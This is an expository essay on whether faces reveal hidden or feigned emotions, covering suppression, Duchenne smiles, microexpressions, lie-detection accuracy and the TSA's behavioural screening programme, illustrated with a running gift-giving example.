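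Most early experiments compared one group of people with another, which can miss small effects because people differ so much in how they react. In *Conceal and Don't Feel as Much?* (2024), Jones, Isaacowitz and Ayduk compared each person with themselves under different instructions and found that suppression reduced negative feelings, though less than reappraisal did. Their two studies had 163 participants aged 18 to 88 and 234 undergraduates, who rated their feelings about unpleasant pictures, according to Kara-Yakoubian's *Expressive suppression can effectively reduce negative emotions under specific conditions* (2024).

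In the second study, the researchers were careful not to tell the suppressors to change what they felt, but participants who receive several instructions can still guess that the researchers expect a different answer for each. The results also differ in direction. In *The simultaneous use of Emotional suppression and Situation selection to regulate emotions*, suppression made people feel worse about the images they saw. It is therefore reasonable to assume that someone hiding distress still feels most of it.

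Outside the laboratory, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the association between expressive suppression and positive affect* (Fernandes and Tone, 2021) combined results from 11,010 people. Those who suppressed more had slightly fewer positive feelings (a correlation of −.16), though in Eastern samples the correlation was practically zero. These correlations cannot show whether suppression reduces positive feelings or whether people with fewer positive feelings are more inclined to suppress.

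### Can the body reveal what the face hides?

Suppressors in the film experiments still felt disgust, and their bodies were more active than usual, but the table shows why it is difficult to use sensors to detect what a face hides. Someone who judged disgust by skin conductance would conclude that the suppressors felt the most disgust and that the watchers and reappraisers felt about the same amount. But the participants' own reports showed that the suppressors felt about as much disgust as the watchers, and the reappraisers felt less.

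The sensors were partly measuring the effort of regulation. During the instructions before the film, the suppressors' skin conductance rose by 0.36, while the watchers' fell by 0.20. Gross suggests that people who knew they would have to manage their emotions were bracing themselves. Holding still alone does not seem to cause the effect. When women in *Hiding feelings* suppressed their reactions to a neutral film, they yawned and bit their lips less, but their physiology did not change.

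Other laboratories have found the bodily effects hard to reproduce. Zaehringer and colleagues pooled experiments with almost 4,500 people who were regulating negative emotions. On average, suppression made people's fingers colder, which suggests more sympathetic activity. But it also lowered their average blood pressure and made their breathing shallower, which suggests less sympathetic activity. It had no reliable effect on heart rate or skin conductance.

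The average difference in skin conductance was about a tenth of a standard deviation. If the readings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen suppressor would have a higher reading than a randomly chosen non-suppressor only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Even a stronger bodily signal would not show which emotion someone feels. Zaehringer and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that found no distinct bodily patterns for emotions such as disgust, sadness and fear. Skin conductance and pupil size mostly follow arousal, or how worked up someone is, whether pleasantly or unpleasantly.

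The startle reflex is more useful for telling pleasant feelings from unpleasant ones. When people tried to reduce negative emotions by any method they liked, they blinked less strongly at a sudden noise. This was the largest average effect in the analysis (0.62 standard deviations), but it came from only five samples. The test would also be impractical at Nora's birthday party, because Tom would have to set off loud noises. Even then, he would learn at most that she was unhappy about something, which might be the cookbook or the thought that her brother isn't coming.

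### What the other person notices

In *The Social Consequences of Expressive Suppression*, Butler, Egloff and colleagues (2003) had pairs of women who had never met watch an upsetting film and then talk about it. In some pairs, the researchers had secretly told one woman to hide her emotions. The partners of these women had larger rises in blood pressure than the partners of women who reappraised or behaved naturally.

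In a second study, partners of suppressors felt less rapport and were less interested in becoming friends. The suppressors also felt worse, unlike those in the film experiments, perhaps because hiding emotions from someone sitting opposite is harder than hiding them while watching a film.

The partners' reactions do not show that they knew what the other woman felt. Gross suggests that suppression removes friendly signals along with unhappy ones. It also takes attention. In one experiment, people watched a film in which a husband confesses to an affair, and those who suppressed their reactions remembered fewer details afterwards. A woman who is controlling her own expression may therefore miss her partner's.

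The harm done by suppressing emotion seems to depend on what suppression means to the person doing it. Butler, Lee and Gross tested this in *Emotion regulation and culture* (2007). Among Americans with Western European values, people who habitually suppressed tended to do so to protect themselves. When the researchers asked people with these values to suppress during a conversation, they became less responsive, and their partners saw them more negatively. These effects were smaller when people with more Asian values suppressed, because they remained more responsive. This fits the idea that people who grow up with display rules favouring restraint learn other ways to show interest.

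Masking an emotion with a smile may avoid the social harm of suppressing it. *Smiling won't make you feel better* (Bahl and Ouimet, 2022) reports an experiment in which 164 women each talked for at least ten minutes with a man who was secretly working for the researchers and had been told to be aloof. One group kept a straight face, one smiled as often as they could and one behaved naturally. The groups did not differ in reported mood, skin conductance or memory of the conversation. But people who later watched videos of the conversations rated the smiling women more favourably than those who behaved naturally, and the straight-faced women less favourably.

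Observers therefore rewarded a display that gave no information about how the women felt. This gives people another reason to mask their feelings instead of just hiding them, so a disappointed friend is more likely to give Tom a misleading smile than a blank face that might make him wonder.

Tom's mistake can harm them both. Gross points out that when we anger someone by accident, their angry expression lets us apologise. If they hide it, we carry on as before and they stay angry.

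### Smiling for a living

Many people are paid to smile as part of their job. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild called this emotional labour in *The Managed Heart* (1983), which drew on her study of flight attendants at Delta Air Lines. She distinguished surface acting, in which workers change only what they show, from deep acting, in which they try to feel what the job requires. For example, trainers encouraged attendants to think of the cabin as their living room and the passengers as guests.

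In 2000 the psychologist Alicia Grandey connected Hochschild's distinction with Gross's model. Surface acting is response modulation and includes suppressing real feelings and faking others. Deep acting changes the feeling itself, often through reappraisal. In a 2003 study of university administrative assistants, Grandey found that those who did more surface acting were more emotionally exhausted, and their colleagues rated them as less warm towards the people they served. Those who did more deep acting were rated as warmer.

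If a waiter at Priya's restaurant deals with a rude customer by telling himself that the man has had a terrible day, his kindness may be sincere, but it doesn't show that he likes serving rude customers. Some people put on a similar performance without being paid, including autistic people who hide their autistic traits from colleagues and friends.

Paid smiles are easier to interpret because observers usually know that the job requires them. Suppose the waiter smiles at 98% of the customers he likes and 90% of those he dislikes. If Priya starts with even odds that he likes a customer, a smile should raise her estimate only to 52%. If he does not smile, it should fall to 17%.

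## Can a smile show whether enjoyment is real?

Priya could learn more from the waiter's smile if something in it showed whether he meant it. The best-known candidate is a movement of the muscle around the eyes, which the French physician Guillaume Duchenne de Boulogne proposed in an 1862 book. He used electrical probes to make single muscles contract, and argued that people can raise the corners of their mouths at will but that only true joy moves the muscle around the eye. Ekman later named the combination of these two movements the Duchenne smile.

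Ekman, Richard Davidson and Friesen tested the idea in *The Duchenne smile* (1990). They recorded people's faces and brain activity during pleasant and unpleasant films, and asked them what they felt. Smiles that involved the eye muscle were more common during the pleasant films. Unlike other smiles, they were also associated with reported enjoyment and with differences in activity between the two sides of the brain.

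In the Facial Action Coding System, each visible movement is a numbered action unit. Every smile contains action unit 12, the lip corner puller, in which the zygomatic major muscle draws the corners of the mouth towards the ears. Action unit 6, the cheek raiser, comes from the outer part of the orbicularis oculi, the ring of muscle around the eye. It lifts the cheeks, narrows the eyes and may produce crow's feet. Coders grade each movement from 1 (a trace) to 5 (the maximum) and call a smile Duchenne if it contains both.

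A smile can meet that definition and still show signs of another emotion. *Methodological Variations to Explore Conflicting Results in the Existing Literature* (2024) used photographs of six "masking" smiles, each with both movements plus a trace of anger, sadness, disgust or fear.

### Smiling on request

The theory depends on the cheek raiser being hard to move deliberately. In 1980, Ekman and two colleagues reported that about 80% of people could not do it. A later study by Pierre Gosselin and colleagues, cited in *Analysis of eye movements in the judgment of enjoyment and non-enjoyment smiles*, found that 60% of adults could.

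Krumhuber and Manstead (2009), in *Can Duchenne smiles be feigned?*, asked people to fake amusement. Krumhuber's doctoral dissertation, *Temporal Aspects of Facial Displays* (2007), describes the experiment in detail. Thirty-two students at Cardiff University looked at jokes, a cartoon and funny clips while a camera on a bookshelf filmed them. They then looked at dull pictures of objects and tried to convince a future viewer that they were watching something funny. The most convincing student would win £10.

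Coders scored 384 smiles and found the eye movement in 70% of the spontaneous ones and 83% of the posed ones. If Priya started by giving a smile a 50% chance of being spontaneous, seeing crinkled eyes should lower her estimate to 46%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that the eye movement did not help distinguish posed smiles from spontaneous ones.

The students could fake the eye movement by smiling hard. The mouth movement in their posed Duchenne smiles had an average strength of 3.37, compared with 2.85 in the spontaneous ones. Smiles without the eye movement averaged only 0.97, but this is misleadingly low. Since the weakest possible smile scores 1, the average must include zeros for students who never smiled that way. Among 30 smiles that Krumhuber selected for later experiments, the averages were about 3.4 with the eye movement and 2.1 without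 it.

People may try less hard without a prize to win. The British Psychological Society describes a study in which Sarah Gunnery and colleagues asked 96 students to act out real and fake pleasure. The students made Duchenne smiles 31% of the time when acting out real pleasure and 24% when acting out fake pleasure.

### Do crinkled eyes only mean a big smile?

Krumhuber and Manstead suggested that strong smiles push up the cheeks whatever the person feels. In *Reconsidering the Duchenne Smile*, Girard, Shandar and colleagues tested this on spontaneous smiles. They used recordings of 136 young adults who heard a joke, improvised a song, sat near a dartboard while someone threw darts at it, and held a hand in ice water. After each task, participants rated how happy, joyful or amused they had felt.

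People smiled during all four tasks, 751 times in total. The strength of the eye movement correlated at .64 with the strength of the mouth movement, but at only .21 with amusement. The strength of the mouth movement correlated slightly more with amusement, at .28.

The researchers then used both movements to predict amusement. With mouth movement held constant, an increase of one standard deviation in eye movement was associated with only 0.08 standard deviations more amusement. When they left mouth movement out, the figure was 0.22. So nearly two thirds of the apparent link between eye movement and amusement came from the link between eye movement and the strength of the smile.

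In a follow-up study, Girard and colleagues counted how often smiles crinkled the eyes when people did and did not feel good. Spice (2021) reports in *"Smiling Eyes" Likely Don't Signify True Happiness After All* that 90% of the smiles that accompanied positive emotion were these "Duchenne" smiles, but so were 80% of the smiles that did not. If an observer starts with even odds that a smiling person feels good, crinkled eyes should raise that estimate only to 53%. Uncrinkled eyes are better evidence because they should lower it to 33%, but the observer will seldom see them.

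Ekman and Mark Frank had already argued that the eye movement is informative mainly in slight or moderate smiles, because strong smiles lift the cheeks automatically. Girard and colleagues instead found that more eye movement predicted more amusement in strong smiles but made no difference to predicted amusement in weak ones. This effect was small and uncertain, so it weakens Ekman and Frank's argument without disproving it.

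The eye muscle may show how intense an emotion is, whether or not it is pleasant. Mattson, Cohn and colleagues (2013) found in *Darwin's Duchenne* that six-month-old babies narrowed their eyes during both stronger smiles and stronger crying faces.

Some psychologists still defend a strong version of the theory. *Duchenne Smiles as Honest Signals of Chronic Positive Mood* (2021) argues that these smiles evolved to help happy people recognise and cooperate with one another, and that unhappy people find them difficult to produce. In *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express* (2022), Krumhuber and Arvid Kappas replied that the studies cited as evidence were mostly inconclusive, irrelevant, incomplete or misread, and that no single study unanimously shows that Duchenne smiles signal only felt pleasure. A theory can fail that demanding standard even if such smiles are a little more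 common among people who feel good, as they were in Girard's data.

The dispute affects research on other subjects because many psychologists still use the eyes to sort smiles into true and false. *Unravelling the relation between altruistic cooperativeness trait, smiles, and cooperation* (2023) used this method, and acknowledges that some of the smiles it classed as true may have expressed negative emotions.

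The strength of a smile can also depend on company. In *Children's Nonverbal Displays of Winning and Losing*, researchers scored the combined strength of eye and mouth movements as Dutch and Chinese children played a game. Chinese children who played alone averaged 0.62 whether they won or lost. In pairs, they averaged 4.65 when they won and 3.40 when they lost. Dutch children's averages stayed between 2.20 and 2.73 in all conditions. Someone who judged enjoyment by strength alone would think that Chinese children enjoyed losing in company far more than winning alone.

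Personality can also affect how well a smile matches what someone feels. *Psychopathic traits alter facial expression of posed and spontaneous smiles* used software to measure the smiles of 102 people. Those with more psychopathic traits smiled longer and more intensely at emotional material, but reported less pleasant feelings.

### Timing and symmetry

Researchers have proposed other clues, some of which a still photograph can't show. Ekman and Friesen predicted that smiles of enjoyment would usually last between half a second and four seconds, and that other smiles would be shorter or longer. In several studies, spontaneous smiles formed and faded more slowly than posed ones, with fewer pauses and jerks. They were also more symmetrical. *The Dynamic Features of Lip Corners in Genuine and Posed Smiles* cites evidence that the lips travel further in deliberate smiles, which fits the exaggeration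 Krumhuber and Manstead saw.

Movement also helps observers tell spontaneous smiles from posed ones. Krumhuber showed 60 students the same smiles either as videos or as five still images. Students who saw the videos rated the spontaneous smiles as more genuine than the posed ones (4.15 against 3.56 on a scale from 1 to 7). Those who saw the stills could not tell the two kinds apart (3.83 against 3.92).

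It is less clear which part of the movement helps. Krumhuber compared the ratings with seven features of the smiles and found that smiles looked more genuine if they were symmetrical and stayed at their peak longer. But in an earlier experiment, she and Kappas varied the timing directly and found that smiles with a longer peak looked less genuine. The later analysis is weaker evidence because it tried to separate the effects of seven features using at most 30 smiles.

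### What a smile detector learns

Software can measure all these movements frame by frame. Hamdi Dibeklioğlu, Albert Ali Salah and Theo Gevers trained programs on 1,240 videos of 400 people smiling at funny clips or posing a smile on request. By 2015 their software sorted nearly 90% of the smiles correctly. People generally get between 55% and 70% right on such tasks, according to studies cited in *Focusing on Mouth Movement to Improve Genuine Smile Recognition*.

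High accuracy on one collection of smiles may not carry over to another. The same paper describes a set in which 92.5% of the genuine smiles and 17.5% of the posed ones had the eye movement. If that set contained equal numbers of each, a program that called every Duchenne smile genuine and every other smile posed would get 87.5% of it right. On equal numbers of genuine and posed smiles from the Cardiff students, the same program would get about 44% right, which is worse than guessing.

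Posed faces can also make emotions look easier to read than they are. *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions* reports three studies, with 470, 438 and 1,500 participants, in which people recognised emotions much better from posed faces than from spontaneous ones.

Even a perfect detector of posed smiles would show only whether Nora smiled deliberately. To learn whether she likes her cookbook, Tom also needs to know whether she felt any enjoyment and, if so, what she enjoyed. The table shows why a deliberate smile is different from an insincere one.

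| | Nora is enjoying herself | Nora is not enjoying herself |
|---|---|---|
| She smiles deliberately | She likes the book and makes sure that Tom can see it | She is disappointed and covers it |
| She smiles without meaning to | She breaks into a smile at the book | She smiles because everyone is staring at her |

Datasets of posed and spontaneous smiles usually contain only two of these four cases. The people who smile deliberately are looking at something dull, and the people who smile spontaneously are watching something funny. A program trained on them can therefore score well by detecting effort rather than enjoyment. It might label Nora's deliberate smile of pleasure as fake and her embarrassed smile as genuine. Many of the smiles in Girard's recordings were of the embarrassed kind. People smiled without being asked while holding a hand in ice water, which does not mean they enjoyed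 it.

A smile can also be honest without expressing enjoyment. Rychlowska et al. distinguish reward smiles, which correspond to smiles of enjoyment, from affiliative smiles, which show that someone is approachable, acknowledges another person or wants to appease them. A waiter who smiles to show a customer that he has seen her is not deceiving her, even if he is not enjoying himself.

Even when we know that someone's enjoyment is real, we may not know what they are enjoying. Krumhuber gives the example of Martin Scorsese, who responded with a Duchenne smile when Roman Polanski won the 2003 Oscar for best director. She doubts that Scorsese was happy. He may have been hiding his disappointment, or he may have been pleased for Polanski. Even a perfect test of enjoyment would not show that he was glad to lose. In a 1991 study she cites, Duchenne smiles were more common after players failed in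 a game than after they succeeded, and were accompanied by glances at the experimenter. The players may have found their failure funny and been sharing the joke, or they may have been trying to ease an awkward moment.

Tom has the same problem. Even if Nora's smile is sincere, it may not mean she likes the gift, because she may be enjoying the party or relieved that it isn't another scarf.

### What observers make of the eyes

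People treat the eyes as a sign of real enjoyment, whether or not they are a reliable one. Across pooled studies, people rated Duchenne smiles as more genuine than other smiles, and the people who made them as more attractive and trustworthy. The difference was larger when the smiles occurred naturally, when observers saw videos, and when researchers had not matched the smiles for strength of mouth movement.

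Krumhuber compared 52 students' judgements of the 30 smiles she had selected with what the smilers had reported feeling. The averages in the table are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Type of smile | Positive feeling the smiler reported | How amused the smiler looked | How genuine the smile looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous, with eye movement, strong feeling | 5.17 | 4.66 | 4.83 |
| Spontaneous, with eye movement, moderate feeling | 3.83 | 3.84 | 4.42 |
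| Spontaneous, without eye movement | 3.93 | 2.56 | 3.47 |
| Posed, with eye movement | 1.61 | 3.77 | 3.71 |
| Posed, without eye movement | 1.72 | 2.73 | 3.52 |

Students judged amusement fairly accurately from spontaneous smiles that crinkled the eyes (Duchenne smiles). But they thought moderately amused people whose eyes did not crinkle were less amused than people who felt almost nothing and whose eyes did. They rated posed Duchenne smiles as less genuine than spontaneous ones, yet still thought the people making them were amused.

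The students may have been responding to the mouth as much as the eyes, because the Duchenne smiles were also stronger. When Krumhuber covered the top half of each face, another group still rated the Duchenne smiles as more genuine. *The Perception and Mimicry of Facial Movements Predict Judgments of Smile Authenticity* also found that stronger smiles look more authentic, and that observers' tendency to copy a smile affects how they judge it.

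Botulinum toxin injections for crow's feet paralyse the outer part of the muscle around the eye. *A Novel Test of the Duchenne Marker* (Etcoff, Stock and colleagues, 2021) used photographs of patients smiling before and after this treatment. Observers rated the smiles from before the treatment as happier and more spontaneous. A delighted patient may therefore look less pleased after the injections than she would have before them.

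How much people rely on the eyes also depends on where they grew up. The evidence from Cardiff and from Girard's recordings suggests that Japanese observers' greater attention to the eyes would seldom help them spot false smiles. *Focusing on Mouth Movement to Improve Genuine Smile Recognition* describes research in which Chinese immigrants to Canada used a smile's intensity, not the eye movement, to judge whether it was genuine. Someone who judges by intensity may think a faint smile with crinkled eyes is merely polite, while a colleague who trusts the eyes takes it as a sign of real pleasure.

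## Can people tell when an emotion is hidden or feigned?

Tom can watch Nora's whole face, not just the muscles around her eyes. He can also listen to her voice and compare her behavior with how she acts when he sees her every week. He might sense that she is pretending without being able to say how he knows.

Most evidence on whether people can detect hidden or feigned emotions comes from research on lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying, typically from recordings about a minute long. On average they were right 54% of the time. Most studies used equal numbers of lies and truths, so guessing would have scored 50%.

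The judges assessed 61% of truths and 47% of lies correctly. They did better on truths because they had a truth bias, a tendency to believe what they heard. Someone who believed everybody would get every truth right and every lie wrong. Researchers separate ability from bias with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which is zero if a judge's verdicts are unrelated to the facts and grows as the judge gets better at telling lies from truths. The average in these studies was 0.24, which corresponds to about 55% accuracy for an unbiased judge.

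Suppose Tom is an average judge and starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Nora is lying about liking the cookbook. He should raise that figure to 55% if he decides that she is lying, and lower it to 46% if he decides that she is telling the truth.

Faces helped observers least. People who watched silent videos were right 50.5% of the time, compared with 53% for those who only heard the speaker and 54% for those who did both. A written transcript was also more useful than a silent video, and observers who could see only the speaker's face did no better than chance. Those who had seen the same person before did slightly better (56% against 52%), though people are also more inclined to believe someone familiar.

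Wanting to be believed can make people less convincing. Observers of silent videos believed 54% of speakers who had no special reason to want to be believed, but only 47% of those who did. Bond and DePaulo suggest that observers expect liars to look tormented and guilty, so an honest person who is anxious about being doubted can look like a liar. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, found that observers also strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent. If Nora loves the book and is desperate for Tom to know it, she may overdo her thanks and look insincere.

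However, people can lie about where they were last night without faking any emotion, and Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which people judged emotions, including concealed ones.

### Feigned disgust, pain and grief

In *Reading Between the Lies*, Porter and ten Brinke (2008) showed people disgusting, sad, frightening, happy and neutral pictures and told them to show what they felt, simulate an emotion they didn't feel, or neutralise or mask a real one. The researchers then examined 697 of these expressions frame by frame, 104,550 frames in all.

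Untrained observers were only slightly better than chance at spotting deceptive expressions, although the faces did contain evidence of pretence. Masked expressions had more traces of inconsistent emotions than genuine ones did, and every participant showed an inconsistent emotion at least once. People also blinked more when masking an emotion and less when neutralising one.

Participants found happiness easier to fake than negative emotions. In *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar*, Burgoon (2018) describes an experiment by Okubo and colleagues in which cheaters put on more intense smiles than cooperative people did, and so could escape detection. She also cites a 2012 study by Porter and colleagues in which observers could not tell genuine from deceptive displays of sadness, fear or disgust.

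People do no better with pain. In a 2014 study by Marian Bartlett and colleagues, observers could not tell real expressions of pain from faked ones, and training raised their accuracy only to 55%.

Because laboratory participants have little to lose, ten Brinke and Porter (2011) analysed 78 public appeals for the return of missing relatives, in which the speakers had a great deal at stake. Courts later convicted half of the speakers of killing the person they were asking for. The killers showed less convincing sadness than the genuine pleaders, with more surprise in the upper face and more happiness in the lower face. *Darwin the Detective* (ten Brinke, Porter and Baker, 2011) examined individual muscles. Genuine pleaders more often contracted the muscles that draw the brows together and pull the mouth down. Killers more often raised their foreheads fully, apparently in a failed attempt to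 look sad, and smiled faintly.

Specialists found these differences by coding the recordings in detail, and the differences are averages across two groups, so they don't mean that an ordinary viewer could pick out a killer. The sample may also lack the most convincing liars, since a killer whom nobody suspected would not have been convicted.

Feigned remorse may matter even more, because courts and parole boards act on it. In a 2009 study, Porter, ten Brinke and Wilson found that psychopathic offenders were granted parole about two and a half times as often as other offenders. The researchers attribute this to the psychopathic offenders' acting, but the results of hearings alone can't show whether displayed emotion or arguments persuaded a board.

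### The search for a very fast clue

Perhaps the telltale signs are there but pass too quickly for anyone to notice. *Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent* (Matsumoto and Hwang, 2018) traces this idea to Haggard and Isaacs, who ran films of psychotherapy sessions at different speeds in the 1960s. They noticed that a patient's face could go from a smile to a grimace and back within three to five frames (an eighth to a fifth of a second), which they couldn't see at normal speed. They compared these moments with what the patients were saying and suggested that mismatches pointed to concealed thoughts and feelings.

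Ekman and Friesen took up the idea in their work on filmed interviews with psychiatric patients, and Ekman's popular books made it famous. Deliberate and spontaneous facial movements depend on different areas of the brain. According to the theory, the two compete when someone tries to hide a strong feeling, and the real emotion shows for an instant. Ekman usually said that a microexpression lasts between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second. Matsumoto and Hwang, who defend the concept, point out that nobody had published measurements to support those limits. The early films ran at 24 frames a second, too slow to establish that an expression had lasted only 1/25 of a second.

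If the clues exist, some people might have learned to see them. Police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists are on average no better than students at detecting lies, but Ekman and his colleague Maureen O'Sullivan tested thousands of people to look for exceptional individuals. They called the few dozen high scorers they found "wizards".

In 2007 Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal objected that luck could explain the wizards' scores. If 10,000 people guessed whether each of ten speakers was lying, about 107 of them would get at least nine right. O'Sullivan replied that her wizards had done well on more than one test. This is a fair answer, because only about six of those 107 would get eight or more right by guessing on a second set of ten. The evidence that the wizards had a real gift therefore depends on how carefully the researchers ran the later tests.

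Porter and ten Brinke's pictures experiment was among the first to measure how often microexpressions occur. They appeared in 2% of the 697 expressions, and 78% of the participants never produced one. None involved the whole face. Microexpressions also occur in people who are hiding nothing. Among the speakers appealing for missing relatives, ten Brinke and Porter counted six microexpressions from the killers and eight from the genuine relatives. In a 2011 study of real and feigned remorse, which Matsumoto and Hwang summarise, microexpressions occurred in fewer than a fifth of the accounts and didn't distinguish real remorse from feigned.

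### Does training help?

The Micro Expressions Training Tool teaches people to recognise these brief expressions. *A test of the micro-expressions training tool* (Jordan et al., 2019) compared people who had used it with people who had received bogus training or none. Each participant judged five videos of people lying or telling the truth. Those trained with the tool did no better than the others, and overall accuracy was slightly below chance. Five videos measure one person's skill only crudely, but they are enough to compare groups of reasonable size.

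Some training does seem to work. Matsumoto et al. (2012) found that a course improved people's judgements of both truths and lies, and removed their slight initial truth bias. But they improved only on videos about mock crimes, not on videos in which people stated opinions, which are closer to Nora's verdict on a cookbook. The course also covered the analysis of statements and other nonverbal behaviour, so the microexpression training may not explain the improvement.

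Burgoon thinks it is a mistake to try to catch liars by their microexpressions. The method works only if lying produces negative emotions, those emotions show on the face in ways people can't control, and the resulting expressions are common and distinctive enough to separate liars from honest people. She accepts that people can't suppress every movement, but finds the other assumptions weak. A liar may feel relief, delight at getting away with it, or nothing in particular. Like Barrett, she also doubts that feelings reliably produce the expected face. Fernández-Dols and colleagues showed people the scene from *The Shining* in which Jack Nicholson attacks with an axe. Eleven viewers said they felt only surprise, but none of them made the standard surprised face.

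Burgoon proposes that observers look for stillness instead. In several experiments, people lying under pressure moved their faces and bodies less than honest people, perhaps because they were controlling themselves too tightly. Stillness may be a better clue than a grimace that almost never appears, but it would be hard to use on Leon, whose face is also still when he is enjoying his dinner.

### The defenders' best evidence

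Matsumoto and Hwang argue that earlier studies found few microexpressions because they counted only those lasting a fifth of a second or less. Ordinary unconcealed expressions last at least half a second, so Matsumoto and Hwang counted everything up to that length. (Burgoon was one of the paper's reviewers.)

Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to either steal a $100 cheque or just look at it. Before reaching the cheque, each participant had to get past a uniformed interviewer at a mock security checkpoint. Participants could earn up to $80 extra if every interviewer believed them, but anyone who failed to convince them had to stay another hour and fill in a long questionnaire. Two experts coded the participants' facial expressions without knowing who was lying. The table shows how many people made at least one negative expression (anger, contempt, disgust, fear or sadness) during the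 three questions that the would-be thieves had to answer with lies.

| Length of expression | Truth-tellers, out of 36 | Liars, out of 40 | Correct if every such expression means a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 seconds | 0 | 1 | 49% |
| Up to 0.3 seconds | 0 | 4 | 53% |
| Up to 0.4 seconds | 0 | 12 | 63% |
| Up to 0.5 seconds | 3 | 19 | 68% |
| Up to 1 second | 10 | 33 | 78% |
| 1 to 6 seconds | 7 | 15 | 58% |

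This is the best support for the theory so far, and it concerns real behaviour under some pressure. But microexpressions as Ekman defined them were useless for spotting liars, because only one person made one. The most successful cut-off, one second, includes many expressions of ordinary length, and the researchers chose it after seeing the data. The liars also reported more guilt and fear by the end of the session, while the truth-tellers reported less. The liars may have made more negative faces because they felt worse, in which case the results are weak evidence that suppressed emotions leak out.

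Matsumoto and Hwang warn that combining the emotions could exaggerate the difference, and they recommend that other researchers repeat the study with more people and a plan fixed in advance. Matsumoto and Wilson (2023) later noted that reviews have found that microexpressions are infrequent and lead to both missed lies and false accusations.

### What an alarm is worth

Someone who detects masked feelings better than chance can still be wrong nearly every time she judges that a person is masking. Suppose an observer is right about 60% of the people who are masking and 60% of the people who are not, which would put her ahead of about six in seven of the groups that Bond and DePaulo reviewed. If she watches 1,000 people, 50 of whom are masking, she will correctly identify 30 of them but also wrongly pick out 380 of the other 950, so about 93% of the people she picks out will not be masking.

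She correctly picks out 30 of the 50 people who are masking, but she also wrongly suspects 380 of the 950 who are sincere, or 40%. Only 30 of the 410 people she suspects, about 7%, are masking. When she suspects someone, Tom should raise his estimate that the person is masking from 5% to 7%, and when she doesn't, he should lower it to 3%. For half her suspicions to be right, she could wrongly suspect only about 3% of the sincere people.

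How often an observer is right when she thinks someone is hiding a feeling depends on how common masking is, even if her skill stays the same. She could be right 60% of the time at a party where half the guests are hiding their feelings about the speeches, and less often where fewer are. Experiments obscure this because they nearly always use half lies and half truths. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines this practice using Bond and DePaulo's data. If only 5% of the statements had been lies, judges with the same habits would have been right 60% of the time instead of 54%, because they tend to believe people and most people would have been honest. They would still have missed more than half the lies.

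The same arithmetic applies to Matsumoto and Hwang's results. Treating any negative expression of up to 0.4 seconds as a sign of lying flagged 30% of the liars and none of the 36 truth-tellers. But with only 36 truth-tellers, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 8%. At that rate, if one traveller in 20 were lying, only about 16% of the alarms would be correct. The share would be lower still when screening for attackers, because far fewer than one traveller in 20 is planning an attack.

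### A test at the airport

In 2003 the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport checkpoints, began trials of Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), a programme to find such travellers by watching how passengers behaved. By 2012 about 3,000 officers were looking for signs of stress, fear or deception at 176 airports. They sent suspicious passengers for extra screening and, if more signs appeared, to the police.

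*Aviation Security* (2013), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found no adequate evidence that the TSA's method of screening passengers by their behaviour worked. The TSA had by then spent about $900 million on it. The review examined four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies and concluded that people who rely on behaviour detect deception no better than chance or only slightly better. Of 25 officers interviewed, 21 said that some of the signs were subjective, and the rate at which officers referred passengers varied widely between airports.

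In the government's own 2011 study, SPOT found more high-risk passengers, such as people carrying forged documents, than random selection did. GAO did not accept this as proof because the officers knew which passengers they had picked at random and which for their behaviour, so they may have treated the two groups differently. The airports had also joined the study at different times of year, when different kinds of people were travelling.

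Burgoon cites figures from the same review showing that only 0.6% of 61,000 referrals in 2011 and 2012 led to an arrest. That is fewer than 400 referrals, and an arrest doesn't show that the person was a threat to an aircraft.

The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the TSA, disagreed with the auditors, but the TSA cut its list of signs from 94 to 36 and sent GAO 178 sources to support the remaining signs. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found valid evidence for only eight of the 36. The TSA ended the separate programme that year and moved its officers into ordinary screening.

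SPOT doesn't show that people are unable to recognise fear, because the officers used many signs besides facial expressions, and GAO judged them by whether they found dangerous passengers, not by whether they read emotions correctly. An officer might correctly see that a passenger is afraid without knowing why. The passenger may be carrying a bomb, but he is much more likely to be afraid of flying, of missing his connection or of the officer staring at him. Matsumoto and Wilson make a similar complaint about laboratory research, which they say has too often treated participants' signs of stress and ambivalence as signs of deception.

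### Sensing an audience

Observers can learn something about preferences from people who are not trying to mislead anyone. In a 2010 study by North, Todorov and Osherson, the faces of people secretly filmed while looking at two photographs revealed which one they preferred. In *Seeing the World through Others' Minds*, Teoh, Wallis and colleagues asked whether a face can also reveal that someone else is in the room.

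Researchers secretly filmed students in Malaysia watching clips chosen to irritate, disgust or surprise them. An experimenter in a lab coat sat opposite them and made notes during half of the clips, and left the room for the other half, saying she had a phone call. Thirty observers then saw silent excerpts, between 2 and 14 seconds long, that showed only the students' heads and shoulders. The observers were more likely to say that a student was being watched when the experimenter was in the room.

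A second group of observers, who knew nothing about the experimenter, rated how much each student was hiding or exaggerating a reaction. They rated disgusted students as hiding more when the experimenter was there, and surprised students as hiding less. So people do notice some of the ways others adjust their expressions when someone else is present, even when they can't see that person.

The ability is real but small. In a third experiment, observers judged British and other European students who were looking at photographs. Their average d′ was 0.24, the same as Bond and DePaulo's average for detecting lies. Teoh and colleagues could not work out how the observers did it. The students didn't look away from the screen more often when they had company. Observers tended to assume that expressive people had company, but those who relied more on this assumption were no more accurate.

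If Tom watches a video of Nora opening a parcel and suspects that somebody is standing behind the camera, he should rely on her smile less, as he would at her birthday party. His suspicion is about her audience, so he still has to find out what she thinks of the parcel.

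## When do children learn that a face can differ from a feeling?

Children begin to hide their own disappointment at about three, but few can explain that someone else's face may hide a feeling until several years later. By about seven, they can also work out what someone wants from a false expression, at least if they have seen the person's true expression too.

### Hiding disappointment

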